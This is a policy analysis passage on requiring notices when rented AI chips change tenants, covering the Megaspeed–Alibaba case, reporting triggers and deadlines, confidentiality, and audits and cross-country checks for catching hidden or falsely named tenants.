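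On November 23, 2026, the Commerce Department added Megaspeed, Apex, Swiftdata and four related companies to the Entity List. It cited a "significant risk" that they were or would become involved in diverting advanced chips. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) notes that the listing does not state that a diversion occurred. Alibaba called Apex's listing "erroneous" and promised to challenge it.

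| Claim | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Megaspeed agreed to supply computing power to Apex | Documented in Megaspeed's internal records |
| The listed companies pose a significant risk of diversion | A formal US judgment, which does not require proof of a diversion |
| Megaspeed or people linked to it made false declarations when buying servers | Under investigation in Singapore |
| Megaspeed helped to send restricted chips to China | An allegation that Megaspeed denies; no public finding of a violation |
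| Alibaba's engineers used the chips remotely | Plausible given the contracts, but undocumented |

In a December 2025 statement, Megaspeed based its denial partly on several on-site checks over six months by BIS, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia, according to China Money Network's *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (2026). Such checks are some evidence against smuggling, but they reveal little about remote users.

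A reporting rule should also cover a tenant becoming an operator through a financing deal. Apex paid Megaspeed and other companies about $4.2 billion in advance, a person familiar with the deals told Reuters, adding that such prepayments are common. Cheong and Liang (2026), in *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via Singapore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny*, traced the connection through company records. Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary Speedmatrix, which had assets of 8.8 billion ringgit (about $2.2 billion) at the end of 2024, pledged its entire business to Apex, according to the Financial Times. If Speedmatrix defaulted, Apex might be able to take it over and so go from tenant to operator without signing a new lease.

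US authorities began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, and Singapore followed in February 2025. They carried out a joint check that June, but Singapore said in November 2026 that it had received only "limited" US help with its investigation into AI chip deals, despite repeated requests. Under a reporting duty, Megaspeed could easily have started by reporting its contract with Apex, because it knew Apex was an Alibaba subsidiary. The governments could then have asked Apex who was using the machines.

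### Passing identification duties down each contract

An operator can require a reseller to identify its customers, keep the records and impose the same terms on any company it sells to. The Malaysian operator then doesn't have to investigate a company it has never dealt with. The Commerce Department's January 2024 proposal, which has not been finalized, took this approach with foreign resellers of American providers' services.

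Each company still has to trust the next one. The operator can cut off a reseller that breaks the contract, but it may never learn of the breach, and a reseller set up for a single deal would lose little by being cut off.

Banks have the same problem when they handle payments for other banks' customers. The Estonian branch of Danske Bank, Denmark's largest bank, served many foreign customers and moved about $160 billion through American banks between 2007 and 2016. The American banks asked questions but depended on Danske for the answers. In 2022, Danske pleaded guilty in the United States to misleading those banks about the branch's customers and its checks on them.

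The wider record of ownership checks in banking is also poor. In 2022, the Financial Action Task Force reported that about half of countries had adequate laws for identifying the owners of companies, but that fewer than one in ten were applying them effectively. Banks at least have supervisors who can inspect their files and fine them. A clause in a private contract comes with no such supervisor, so it should only supplement a legal duty.

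### Making the last seller report

The company that deals directly with the user should have its own duty to report. In the Malaysian example, Singapore law would require the reseller to file the subsidiary's name, its ultimate parent, the number of chips and the dates, with the same reference number as the operator's notice.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has done something similar in chipmaking. Its *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) concerns checks by foundries, which manufacture chips that other companies design, and by the firms that package the chips. According to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026), foundries must send BIS quarterly reports with know-your-customer (KYC) information on certain designers. This makes sense because a foundry deals directly with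 the designer and BIS usually doesn't.

According to Morrison Foerster, the chipmaking rules also presume that certain advanced chips are restricted data center chips when the designer is neither approved nor authorized, and they limit how a foundry can overcome that presumption. A law on rentals could similarly presume that everything a reseller buys goes to a foreign user until the reseller accounts for it.

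For the 90-day lease, the reseller would have to account for 4.32 million chip-hours. It would name its large customers, give a total for the small ones and declare any idle time. If it could account for only 3 million, the other 1.32 million would go on the register with the user's nationality marked "not established". This would overstate foreign use when a reseller simply kept bad records, so governments should publish those hours separately.

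A marketplace would count as the last seller even if it owned no chips. A reseller in a country outside the agreement would have no duty to file, so the operator should have to get the information itself or refuse the business. Pooled networks remain a gap. If no company runs the network, only the machines' owners are left to report, and each may have supplied a small part of the job to somebody they can't name.

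### Barring large sub-leases

Governments could also ban sub-leases above a certain size, so that large tenants would have to sign with the operator. With a limit of 12,000,000 TPP, as in the November rule, nobody could sub-let more than 757 H100s to one customer.

A ban would hurt some legitimate businesses. A company that leases a whole cluster may get better prices or financing than its customers could, and it bears the risk that some chips sit idle. A three-party contract would do less damage. The reseller would keep its margin, but any tenant above the limit would also have to sign with the operator and prove its identity.

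Both versions would give the operator the names of its largest tenants, but would not reveal a tenant renting on someone else's behalf or one renting smaller blocks from several resellers.

### Sharing customer identifiers between providers

Suppose a Chinese laboratory rents 150 H100s from each of ten providers. It has 1,500 in total, but no provider would have to report it under the thresholds suggested earlier. Splitting chips among sites can keep each site below a limit in the same way.

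Avellar and Grunewald propose audits that would use allocation logs and bills to work out how much computing each customer received. They think the audits would probably need a platform where cloud providers share information, like those that financial institutions use against fraud. US law lets banks share information about suspected money laundering with one another and protects them from lawsuits for doing so, but it doesn't require them to share it.

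Cloud providers compete for the same customers, so sharing customer names could create antitrust problems. Egan and Heim wanted the US government to publish guidance on what providers may share. Sending the data to a regulator would be safer than sending it to competitors. The regulator could add up the totals and tell a provider only that one of its customers had crossed the threshold.

The regulator would need a common code for each tenant's ultimate parent. Otherwise, Apex at one provider and Alibaba at another would look like unrelated customers. Financial companies already use a 20-character code called the Legal Entity Identifier, which could work for rentals too.

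Providers would also have to start sharing customer identifiers at a level well below the reporting threshold. If they shared the identifiers of every customer with at least 20 H100s, a laboratory would have to split its rentals among about 40 providers to collect 757 chips unnoticed. Shared identifiers would not help if the laboratory rented through companies with no visible connection to it.

### Treating warning signs as knowledge

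BIS guidance requires exporters to ask questions when a transaction has "red flags", such as an order that doesn't fit the buyer's business. Exporters also can't "self-blind", for example by telling sales staff to discourage customers from discussing how they will use a product. A reporting law could apply the same standard to compute rentals. If an operator ignored clear warning signs and reported only the reseller, the law would treat the operator as having known there was another user.

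A warning sign might be a reseller with hardly any staff booking thousands of accelerators, or a deposit from an unrelated company. The Straits Times saw no signs of activity when it visited Megaspeed's Singapore office in October 2025, according to a photo caption in Cheong and Liang's article. The quiet office proves little by itself, since the company's machines were in other countries, but together with billions of dollars in prepayments it would have been a good reason to ask who the users were.

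This standard works poorly against an intermediary with a real business. Avellar and Grunewald warn that a sophisticated buyer can set up or acquire a front company whose business would justify heavy compute use. Penalties also come after the violation. Acting on its own, BIS can fine a foreign reseller, but an arrest requires an indictment and extradition. A Singapore regulator could act much faster against a reseller in Singapore.

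### Which users would each remedy miss?

The sizes below are for H100s rented for 90 days, with a quarterly reporting threshold of about 200 chips.

| Remedy | Users it would still miss |
|---|---|
| Duties passed down contracts | Users with fewer than about 200 chips, and users of any size if one company in the chain lies |
| Reports by the last seller | Users with fewer than about 200 chips from each seller, and users of any size if the seller lies |
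| Ban on large sub-leases | Users who sub-let up to 757 chips from each reseller, and larger ones that rent in another company's name |
| Shared identifiers | Users with fewer than 20 chips at each provider, and users of any size behind unconnected front companies |
| Warning signs as knowledge | Users of any size whose intermediary looks ordinary |

Missing a university with eight chips is acceptable because it keeps the paperwork down. Governments should worry about large users with a dishonest intermediary. If the Singapore reseller invents a plausible local customer, the register will list 2,000 H100s with a Singapore user. That is worse than an entry marked "not established", because it gives nobody a reason to investigate.

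## Writing the notice and checking it

A notice needs checking because a reseller could put an invented customer on the register. Writing the notice is easier than checking it, since it fits on one page and the companies involved already have most of the information. Audits and comparisons between countries can catch many omissions, but they are much less effective when an operator and a reseller have agreed to give the same false account.

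### What proposals for AI agreements say about cloud customers

Published proposals for checking AI agreements deal mainly with chips and the work that runs on them. Baker and colleagues would require organizations that own or use large clusters, including cloud providers, to declare what they own and what they use it for. They call a cluster large if it has the power of thousands of high-end chips, so the 2,000 H100s in the Malaysian example are near the bottom of the range.

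Because this duty covers users as well as owners, a provider and its customer might both declare the same cluster, and comparing their declarations could reveal an unreported tenant. But most of the declared content would describe the customer's work, including its model weights, training data and code. Inspectors would test these using technology that keeps them secret. A cloud customer would have to hand over far more than a notice of a lease requires. A notice does require checking who owns an AI company, which is not one of the proposal's aims.

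Baker and colleagues also discuss two problems with rentals. First, a country outside an agreement could rent chips to a country inside it, so they suggest using export controls and energy policy to keep AI hardware in cooperative states. Second, it may be unclear whether a provider or its customer is to blame for a violation. They would handle this with a duty to report, so that a provider's failure to report a violation could suggest complicity. This principle is useful, but an operator's failure to report is weak evidence of complicity if a reseller deceived it.

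Scher and Thiergart consider how the United States and China could check each other when governments are closely involved in AI projects. Their compute accounting tracks what a data center's chips do, so its records could stay accurate even if a new company took over the same job on the same chips.

That is reasonable for the rules these researchers have in mind, since a ban on very large training runs applies no matter who rents the chips. A government that wants to know who holds computing power also needs the tenants' names, owners and lease dates.

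### What to put in the notice

A notice of a tenancy change needs the following information:

- **The lease:** a reference number, the event that triggered the notice, the start and end dates, and the type of service.
- **The chips:** the address of the site, the exact chip model, the number of accelerators, their TPP and the reserved chip-hours.
- **The companies:** the operator, the chip owner, any resellers, the tenant and the tenant's ultimate parent, with a country for each.
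- **Other users:** any other company that will use the chips or receive models trained on them.
- **The ownership check:** what evidence the filer used, and whether the tenant's nationality is "established" or "not established".

The Bureau of Industry and Security requires some chip exporters to provide a list of remote users, but that list covers only part of this because it leaves out quantities and dates.

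Avellar and Grunewald suggest that companies collect much more from risky chip buyers, including the percentage each shareholder owns, the names of directors and executives, the intended use and a declaration that the use is not military. An operator should keep similar records on its largest tenants but not put them all in the notice. Directors' names don't help anyone count foreign compute, and a tenant can change what it uses the compute for after it logs in.

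The notice should also leave out the price and whether the lease has a US license. Serving a Chinese-owned tenant on this scale can require a license under the November rule that Morrison Foerster describes, and operators would be less willing to report honestly to Malaysia if the form also exposed them to US penalties.

### Events that require a notice

These triggers use the thresholds suggested earlier, 12,000,000 TPP for advance notices and 3,200,000 TPP for smaller amounts:

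| Event | Who files | Deadline | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| New lease above 12,000,000 TPP | Operator | Before the tenant first logs in | The subsidiary leases 2,000 H100s |
| Expansion by at least 3,200,000 TPP | Operator | Before the tenant gets the extra chips | The lease grows to 2,300 H100s |
| Sub-lease above 12,000,000 TPP | Company that sub-lets the chips | Before the new user first logs in | The subsidiary gives 800 H100s to an affiliate |
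| Change in the tenant's ownership | Company that has the contract with the tenant | Within 10 days of the sale | The parent sells the subsidiary on day 40 |
| End of a lease | Operator | Within 10 days | The operator cuts the subsidiary off on day 60 |

Operators should add up expansions since the last notice. Otherwise, a tenant could add 100 chips every week without triggering a new notice. A renewal should count as a new lease even if the tenant and the chips stay the same, because it gives the tenant more compute.

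The notice at the end of a lease is easy to forget because nobody is worried about a tenant that has left, but without it the register would gradually fill with former tenants. The notice should also state how many chip-hours the tenant actually had, because some leases end early.

When a foreign company buys a domestic tenant that already rents more than 12,000,000 TPP, the operator should file a full notice, as it would for a new foreign customer.

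### When to file

Suppose the subsidiary's 90-day lease runs from March 1 through May 29, 2027. Malaysia forwards every report to its partners within five days, and periodic reports are due 30 days after the period ends. The filing rule then makes a large difference to how much computing the subsidiary can do before other governments learn of the lease:

| Filing rule | Operator's deadline | Partners know by | Chip-hours available to the tenant by then |
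|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days before the start | January 30 | February 4 | 0 |
| The day before the start | February 28 | March 5 | 240,000 |
| Within five days of the start | March 5 | March 10 | 480,000 |
| Quarterly | April 30 | May 5 | 3.17 million |
| Twice a year | July 30 | August 4 | 4.32 million, the whole lease |

Thirty days' warning would give governments the most time, but it is impossible for customers that book chips half an hour before they need them. It would also reveal planned deals that later collapse.

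For a 90-day lease, filing the notice within five days of the start works almost as well as filing it the day before, but it works badly for a short, very large lease. A tenant with 20,000 H100s gets 2.4 million chip-hours in five days, more than half of what the subsidiary gets in 90 days.

The best rule is therefore to require the notice before the tenant first logs in, however late the booking. The operator could build this step into its booking system and would not have to wait for a reply. If it had not finished checking the tenant's owners, it could mark the nationality "not established" and correct the entry within 10 days.

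Quarterly reports would still cover on-demand use and smaller tenants. Reports twice a year would be too slow for anything except statistics.

### Who receives the notice

The operator should file the notice with a regulator in the host state, who can visit the site. In November 2026, Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said his government was considering a law to monitor data centers. Companies planning to build a data center would have to disclose its operator, its location and the number of GPUs they were bringing in, according to Reuters' *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026).

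Johari's list didn't include tenants. Adding them would require more than another line on the application form, because a data center's tenants will change many times after it opens.

Malaysia seems to have some records of data center tenants. *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) reports that the trade ministry used records from the country's investment agency to check Megaspeed's Indonesian subsidiary, which the United States had blacklisted. The ministry concluded that the subsidiary was neither an operator nor a tenant of a Malaysian data center.

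It is unclear how complete these records are, or what the agency means by a tenant. In the data center business, a tenant is often a company that rents space for its own machines. The New York Times reported that Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a Johor data center belonging to the Malaysian company YTL. A list of companies renting space there might include Speedmatrix but not Alibaba. A notification law should therefore define a tenant as the company that gets the use of the chips.

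Collecting the information looks manageable. Malaysia had 55 data centers in operation in November 2026, according to the Business Times. Many of them may have no large foreign tenant.

### Keeping names confidential

Other governments can learn a lot from a notice without seeing the tenant's name. Malaysia could replace the ultimate parent's name with a code before passing the notice on, but every country would have to use the same code for the same parent.

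The parent's name can be hidden by putting its Legal Entity Identifier, the standard code for companies in finance, through a hash function with a secret key that the partners don't have. A hash function is a formula that turns any text into a string of characters that nobody can turn back into the original. The key is necessary because the identifiers are public. Without it, a partner could put the whole list through the same formula and look for a match, which would reveal the name.

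A small neutral secretariat could hold the key. Each government would send it the full notices, and the secretariat would assign the codes, compare notices from different countries and ask about any differences. It would release a name only if the host state agreed or if a serious difference remained unexplained after, say, 15 days.

The secretariat would be an obvious target for spies. It could limit the damage by deleting names two years after a lease ended and by never collecting prices or descriptions of the work. A harder problem is that the United States and China would both have to trust its staff. If they don't, the secretariat could fall back on giving less trusted governments only totals.

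Codes don't hide the identity of very large tenants. Anyone who has read about ByteDance's plans in Malaysia could guess the tenant in a new 36,000-chip lease there. For leases that large, the secretariat should give most governments a range for the number of chips, such as "more than 10,000 accelerators", and the month instead of the exact dates.

States have shared more sensitive information than this. Baker and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were, even though this could have helped the other side choose targets. That precedent is less reassuring for companies because, unlike missile bases, they have commercial rivals. Baker and colleagues also consider information about who owns a cluster less sensitive than information about the models on it.

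### The notice for the Malaysian lease

The table below shows the full notice the Malaysian regulator would hold once the Singapore reseller had supplied the subsidiary's details. The last column shows how much of the same form can be completed from public reports for ByteDance's planned cluster in Malaysia.

| Field | Lease of 2,000 H100s | ByteDance's planned cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Reference number | MY-2027-0148 | None |
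| Event | New lease | New lease |
| Site | Street address in Malaysia | Malaysia |
| Operator | The Malaysian operator | Aolani Cloud |
| Chip owner | The Japanese company | Aolani Cloud |
| Resellers | The Singapore reseller | None reported |
| Tenant | The subsidiary, incorporated in Singapore | ByteDance, or a subsidiary |
| Ultimate parent | The Chinese company, with managers in Beijing | ByteDance, with headquarters in Beijing |
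| Other users | None | Unknown |
| Chips | 2,000 H100s, SXM version | 36,000 B200s in GB200 racks |
| TPP | 31.7 million | 1.44 billion |
| Dates | March 1 to May 29, 2027 | Unknown |
| Reserved chip-hours | 4.32 million | Unknown |
| Service | Bare chips | Unknown |
| Nationality | China, established from a signed declaration and company registers | China, from public information |

The ByteDance column relies on the Wall Street Journal's unnamed sources. Reuters relayed that ByteDance would use the cluster for research outside China and to serve customers worldwide. Tom's Hardware identified the hardware as GB200 racks. At 40,000 TPP per accelerator, the cluster would be 120 times the threshold for an advance notice.

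According to The Decoder, Aolani's holding company is in the Cayman Islands, and Aolani says its customers do not own the chips or have any claim on them. ByteDance would therefore never appear in a register of chip owners.

The dates are the most important blanks. Without them, nobody can tell whether ByteDance would have access to the cluster for a year or for most of the chips' useful life.

### What happens when the tenant is sold on day 40

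On April 9, the fortieth day of the lease, the Chinese company sells the subsidiary to a company in Indonesia. The subsidiary keeps its name, staff and passwords, and its jobs run without interruption, so the operator has no reason to notice the sale.

The reseller's contract requires the subsidiary to disclose the sale. The reseller then has until April 19 to file an amendment in Singapore under the original reference number, and Singapore passes it to Malaysia and the other partners by April 24. That is day 55 of the lease, with 35 days remaining. If governments relied on quarterly reports, they would not learn of the sale until July, after the lease had ended.

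The amendment changes three entries on the register:

| Entry | Before the sale | After the sale |
|---|---|---|
| Ultimate parent | The Chinese company | The Indonesian company |
| Chip-hours credited to China | 4.32 million reserved | 1.92 million, for days 1 to 40 |
| Chip-hours credited to Indonesia | 0 | 2.4 million, for days 41 to 90 |

The total is still 4.32 million, so nobody counts the chips twice. Malaysia's own count of chips on its territory doesn't change at all.

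The amendment should also state what the Chinese company keeps, such as a model it copied out before the sale. If the sale is a sham and the Chinese company's engineers keep using the chips until the lease ends, the amendment has to name the Chinese company as another user, and leaving it out would be a violation.

If the buyer were another Chinese company, the national totals would stay the same. The reseller should still file the amendment, because governments add up rentals by the tenants' ultimate parent. Two leases that were each too small to report could together exceed the threshold once the tenants had the same parent.

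### Auditing the operator's records

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found that the EU's AI rules, the revoked US order and the UK's voluntary system all relied on companies' own figures for computing power, and none included an independent technical way to check them. However, Ansari considers cloud providers' billing records and technical data usable for monitoring now, although each provider's records cover only its own customers.

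Avellar and Grunewald propose to use these records in what they call compute provisioning audits. Their method draws on earlier work by Heim and colleagues and has four steps:

1. **Collect the records.** The provider gathers logs of which chips it allocated to each customer, along with bills or usage records. It adds measurements such as power consumption where it has them. In the Malaysian example, the allocation log should show 2,000 H100s in the reseller's account for 90 days.
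2. **Calculate each customer's computing.** The provider estimates the FLOP with the same formula used earlier for the Malaysian lease. If it can't measure utilization, it uses a standard assumption or an estimate from power consumption.
3. **Add up and compare.** The provider totals all of a customer's jobs and compares the result with the hours it billed. If the log showed 2,300 chips in the reseller's account but the bills covered only 2,000, there would be 648,000 chip-hours that nobody had paid for.
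4. **Report.** Twice a year, the provider sends the totals for each customer, with supporting records, to BIS or to an accredited auditor.

The comparison in step 3 is the most useful part for a register of tenants. An operator that wants to hide a customer has to make matching changes to its allocation logs and bills, and explain where the money came from.

Avellar and Grunewald rate the audits' effectiveness as "medium", meaning that an audit gives meaningful assurance but a sophisticated actor could evade it. The rating is their own judgment, because nobody has tested such audits in export control. They also describe the method as relatively invasive. The US government has no system for accrediting such auditors.

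Even "medium" may be too generous for the procedure as Avellar and Grunewald describe it, because the cloud provider carries out all four steps and a dishonest provider could send in false totals. They acknowledge that companies could falsify the documents that most of their methods depend on.

An audit would be much stronger if the auditor copied the logs from the operator's systems and compared the bills with bank records. It could also choose machines and dates at random after the quarter had ended. Suppose undeclared customers had used 5% of the server-days at a site, where a server-day is one server for one day. If the auditor picked 60 server-days at random and traced each to a customer, the chance of hitting at least one undeclared customer would be:

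1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95%

That calculation assumes the operator can't produce a convincing false record for whichever day the auditor picks, but an operator with a complete second set of books could.

In a notification system, the Malaysian regulator would take BIS's place and receive the totals every quarter. Step 2 would be optional, because the register counts chip-hours. But even a perfect audit might confirm only that the reseller had 2,000 H100s for 90 days, not on whose behalf it had them.

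### Matching reports from different countries

Matching can fill that gap, because it uses records from companies the operator doesn't control. Each government would require its companies to file a short report on any large lease they took part in, giving the reference number, the chips, the dates and the next company in the chain.

When the host state, the operator's home state and the tenant's home state are all different, as in ByteDance's rental in Norway, their reports give three accounts of the same lease. In the Malaysian example, the host is also the operator's home state, so the two roles give only one account. That account has to be compared with Japan's report from the chip owner and Singapore's from the reseller. If China joined the agreement, it could add a report from the parent company.

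The secretariat would pair the reports by reference number. If an operator had never filed a notice, there would be no number, and the secretariat would have to match the reports by site, chip model and dates. It should ignore small differences between the totals, since a broken server or a time zone can easily change a total by 1% or 2%.

The larger differences have several possible explanations:

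- **Singapore has a report and Malaysia has none.** The operator failed to file, or Malaysia decided not to pass the notice on.
- **Malaysia reports 2,000 chips and Singapore reports 1,500.** The reseller may have 500 idle chips or a customer it has not declared.
- **Malaysia names the reseller and Singapore names the subsidiary.** Nobody has necessarily done anything wrong. The operator reported the customer it knew, and Singapore's report identifies the user.
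- **Malaysia reports a lease through May and Singapore reports one through April.** The tenant may have left early, or the reseller may have passed the last month to somebody else.

A difference justifies asking a question but doesn't prove cheating. Baker and colleagues list possible responses to ambiguous evidence in order of severity. A government could request an explanation, investigate one site, demand more intrusive checks, ask for a temporary halt or impose a partial penalty. For a missing notice about 2,000 chips, an explanation and perhaps a visit from the host state's regulator would usually be enough.

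Matching fails when every report contains the same false name, or when a single government can withhold all the reports.

### Accounting for every chip-hour at a site

A tenant that appears in no country's reports still uses chips, so an auditor can look for it by accounting for all the chip-hours at a site, including those used by domestic customers. Scher and Thiergart describe this kind of compute accounting for training runs rather than customers.

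Suppose the 2,000 H100s are part of a site with 5,000. Over the 90 days, the site has 10.8 million chip-hours available, and the auditor finds the following uses:

| Use | Chip-hours |
|---|---|
| The Singapore reseller | 4.32 million |
| Malaysian customers | 4.10 million |
| The operator's own work | 0.60 million |
| Repairs and idle time | 1.00 million |
| Unexplained | 0.78 million |
| **Total** | **10.80 million** |

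The unexplained hours are equivalent to about 361 H100s for the whole period, which is above the 200-chip level for a quarterly report. The operator would have to explain them, and any hours it couldn't explain would go on the register as "not established".

A dishonest operator would probably hide a customer's hours under another heading, such as idle time. Electricity records can help reveal this, because a busy H100 draws up to 700 watts and an idle one perhaps 100. If all 1 million hours reported as repairs and idle time were really work, the chips would use up to 600 extra megawatt-hours, about 8% of what the site's chips would use at full power. Meters on individual servers would show the difference clearly, but it might be hard to see in the bill for a whole building with changing cooling needs.

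Ansari warns that power readings alone can't distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, and that no published study gives an error rate. This matters less when the auditor only wants to know whether supposedly idle chips were busy.

The calculation also depends on an accurate count of the chips. An operator could leave 500 accelerators off its inventory and rent them out without recording it, so inspectors have to count the machines themselves. They also have to check that the machines work. In a 2026 case that Avellar and Grunewald describe, US prosecutors alleged that men linked to the server maker Super Micro had sent restricted servers to China and replaced them with dummies carrying copied serial-number labels.

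Site accounting, even if perfect, can't reveal a data center that nobody has declared. Baker and colleagues treat finding undeclared sites as a separate task and warn that a system of checks is only as strong as its weakest part. A government could look for hidden sites through chip sales, electricity connections and intelligence.

New technology may eventually make the ledger harder to fake. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a device that would record digital fingerprints of all data entering and leaving a cluster, so that auditors could later look for undeclared work. Meters built into the chips are further off. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop them and another four years for them to come into widespread use. Neither technology would reveal who owns a tenant, so governments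 have no reason to wait for either before requiring notices.

### What the checks would miss

| Check | False tenant name | Missing tenant | Colluding operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit of the operator's records | Usually missed, unless the payments come from somebody else | Found if the logs and bills disagree | Missed if it has falsified all its records consistently |
| Matching reports | Found if another company reports the real name | Found if another state has a report | Found if the owner or reseller reports honestly |
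| Accounting for a site's chip-hours | Missed | Found if the tenant used many chips | Found if inspectors count the chips and measure power themselves, but missed if a false customer covers the hours |

The checks are best at finding missing tenants, because omitting one creates a gap in the logs, the bills or another country's reports. A false name leaves no gap, so the hours would still add up and the bills would still be correct if the reseller reported the subsidiary's 2,000 H100s under the name of a Malaysian engineering company.

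To catch this, the regulator has to contact the named tenant. It could ask the engineering company to explain what it uses 2,000 accelerators for, and to place a file with a random code on the rented machines within an hour. A company that had only lent its name might fail, but a better-prepared one would pass the request on to the real user, so the test would mostly catch companies that hadn't planned for it.

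When the operator and reseller are working together, the best evidence may come from their employees. A support engineer knows who calls when a job crashes, and an accountant knows who pays. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programs relatively simple and ready to use, but they warn that success depends on how many people know about the scheme and how loyal they are. A large operator would have much more trouble keeping dozens of employees quiet about a false customer than a reseller whose three employees are all relatives of the owner.
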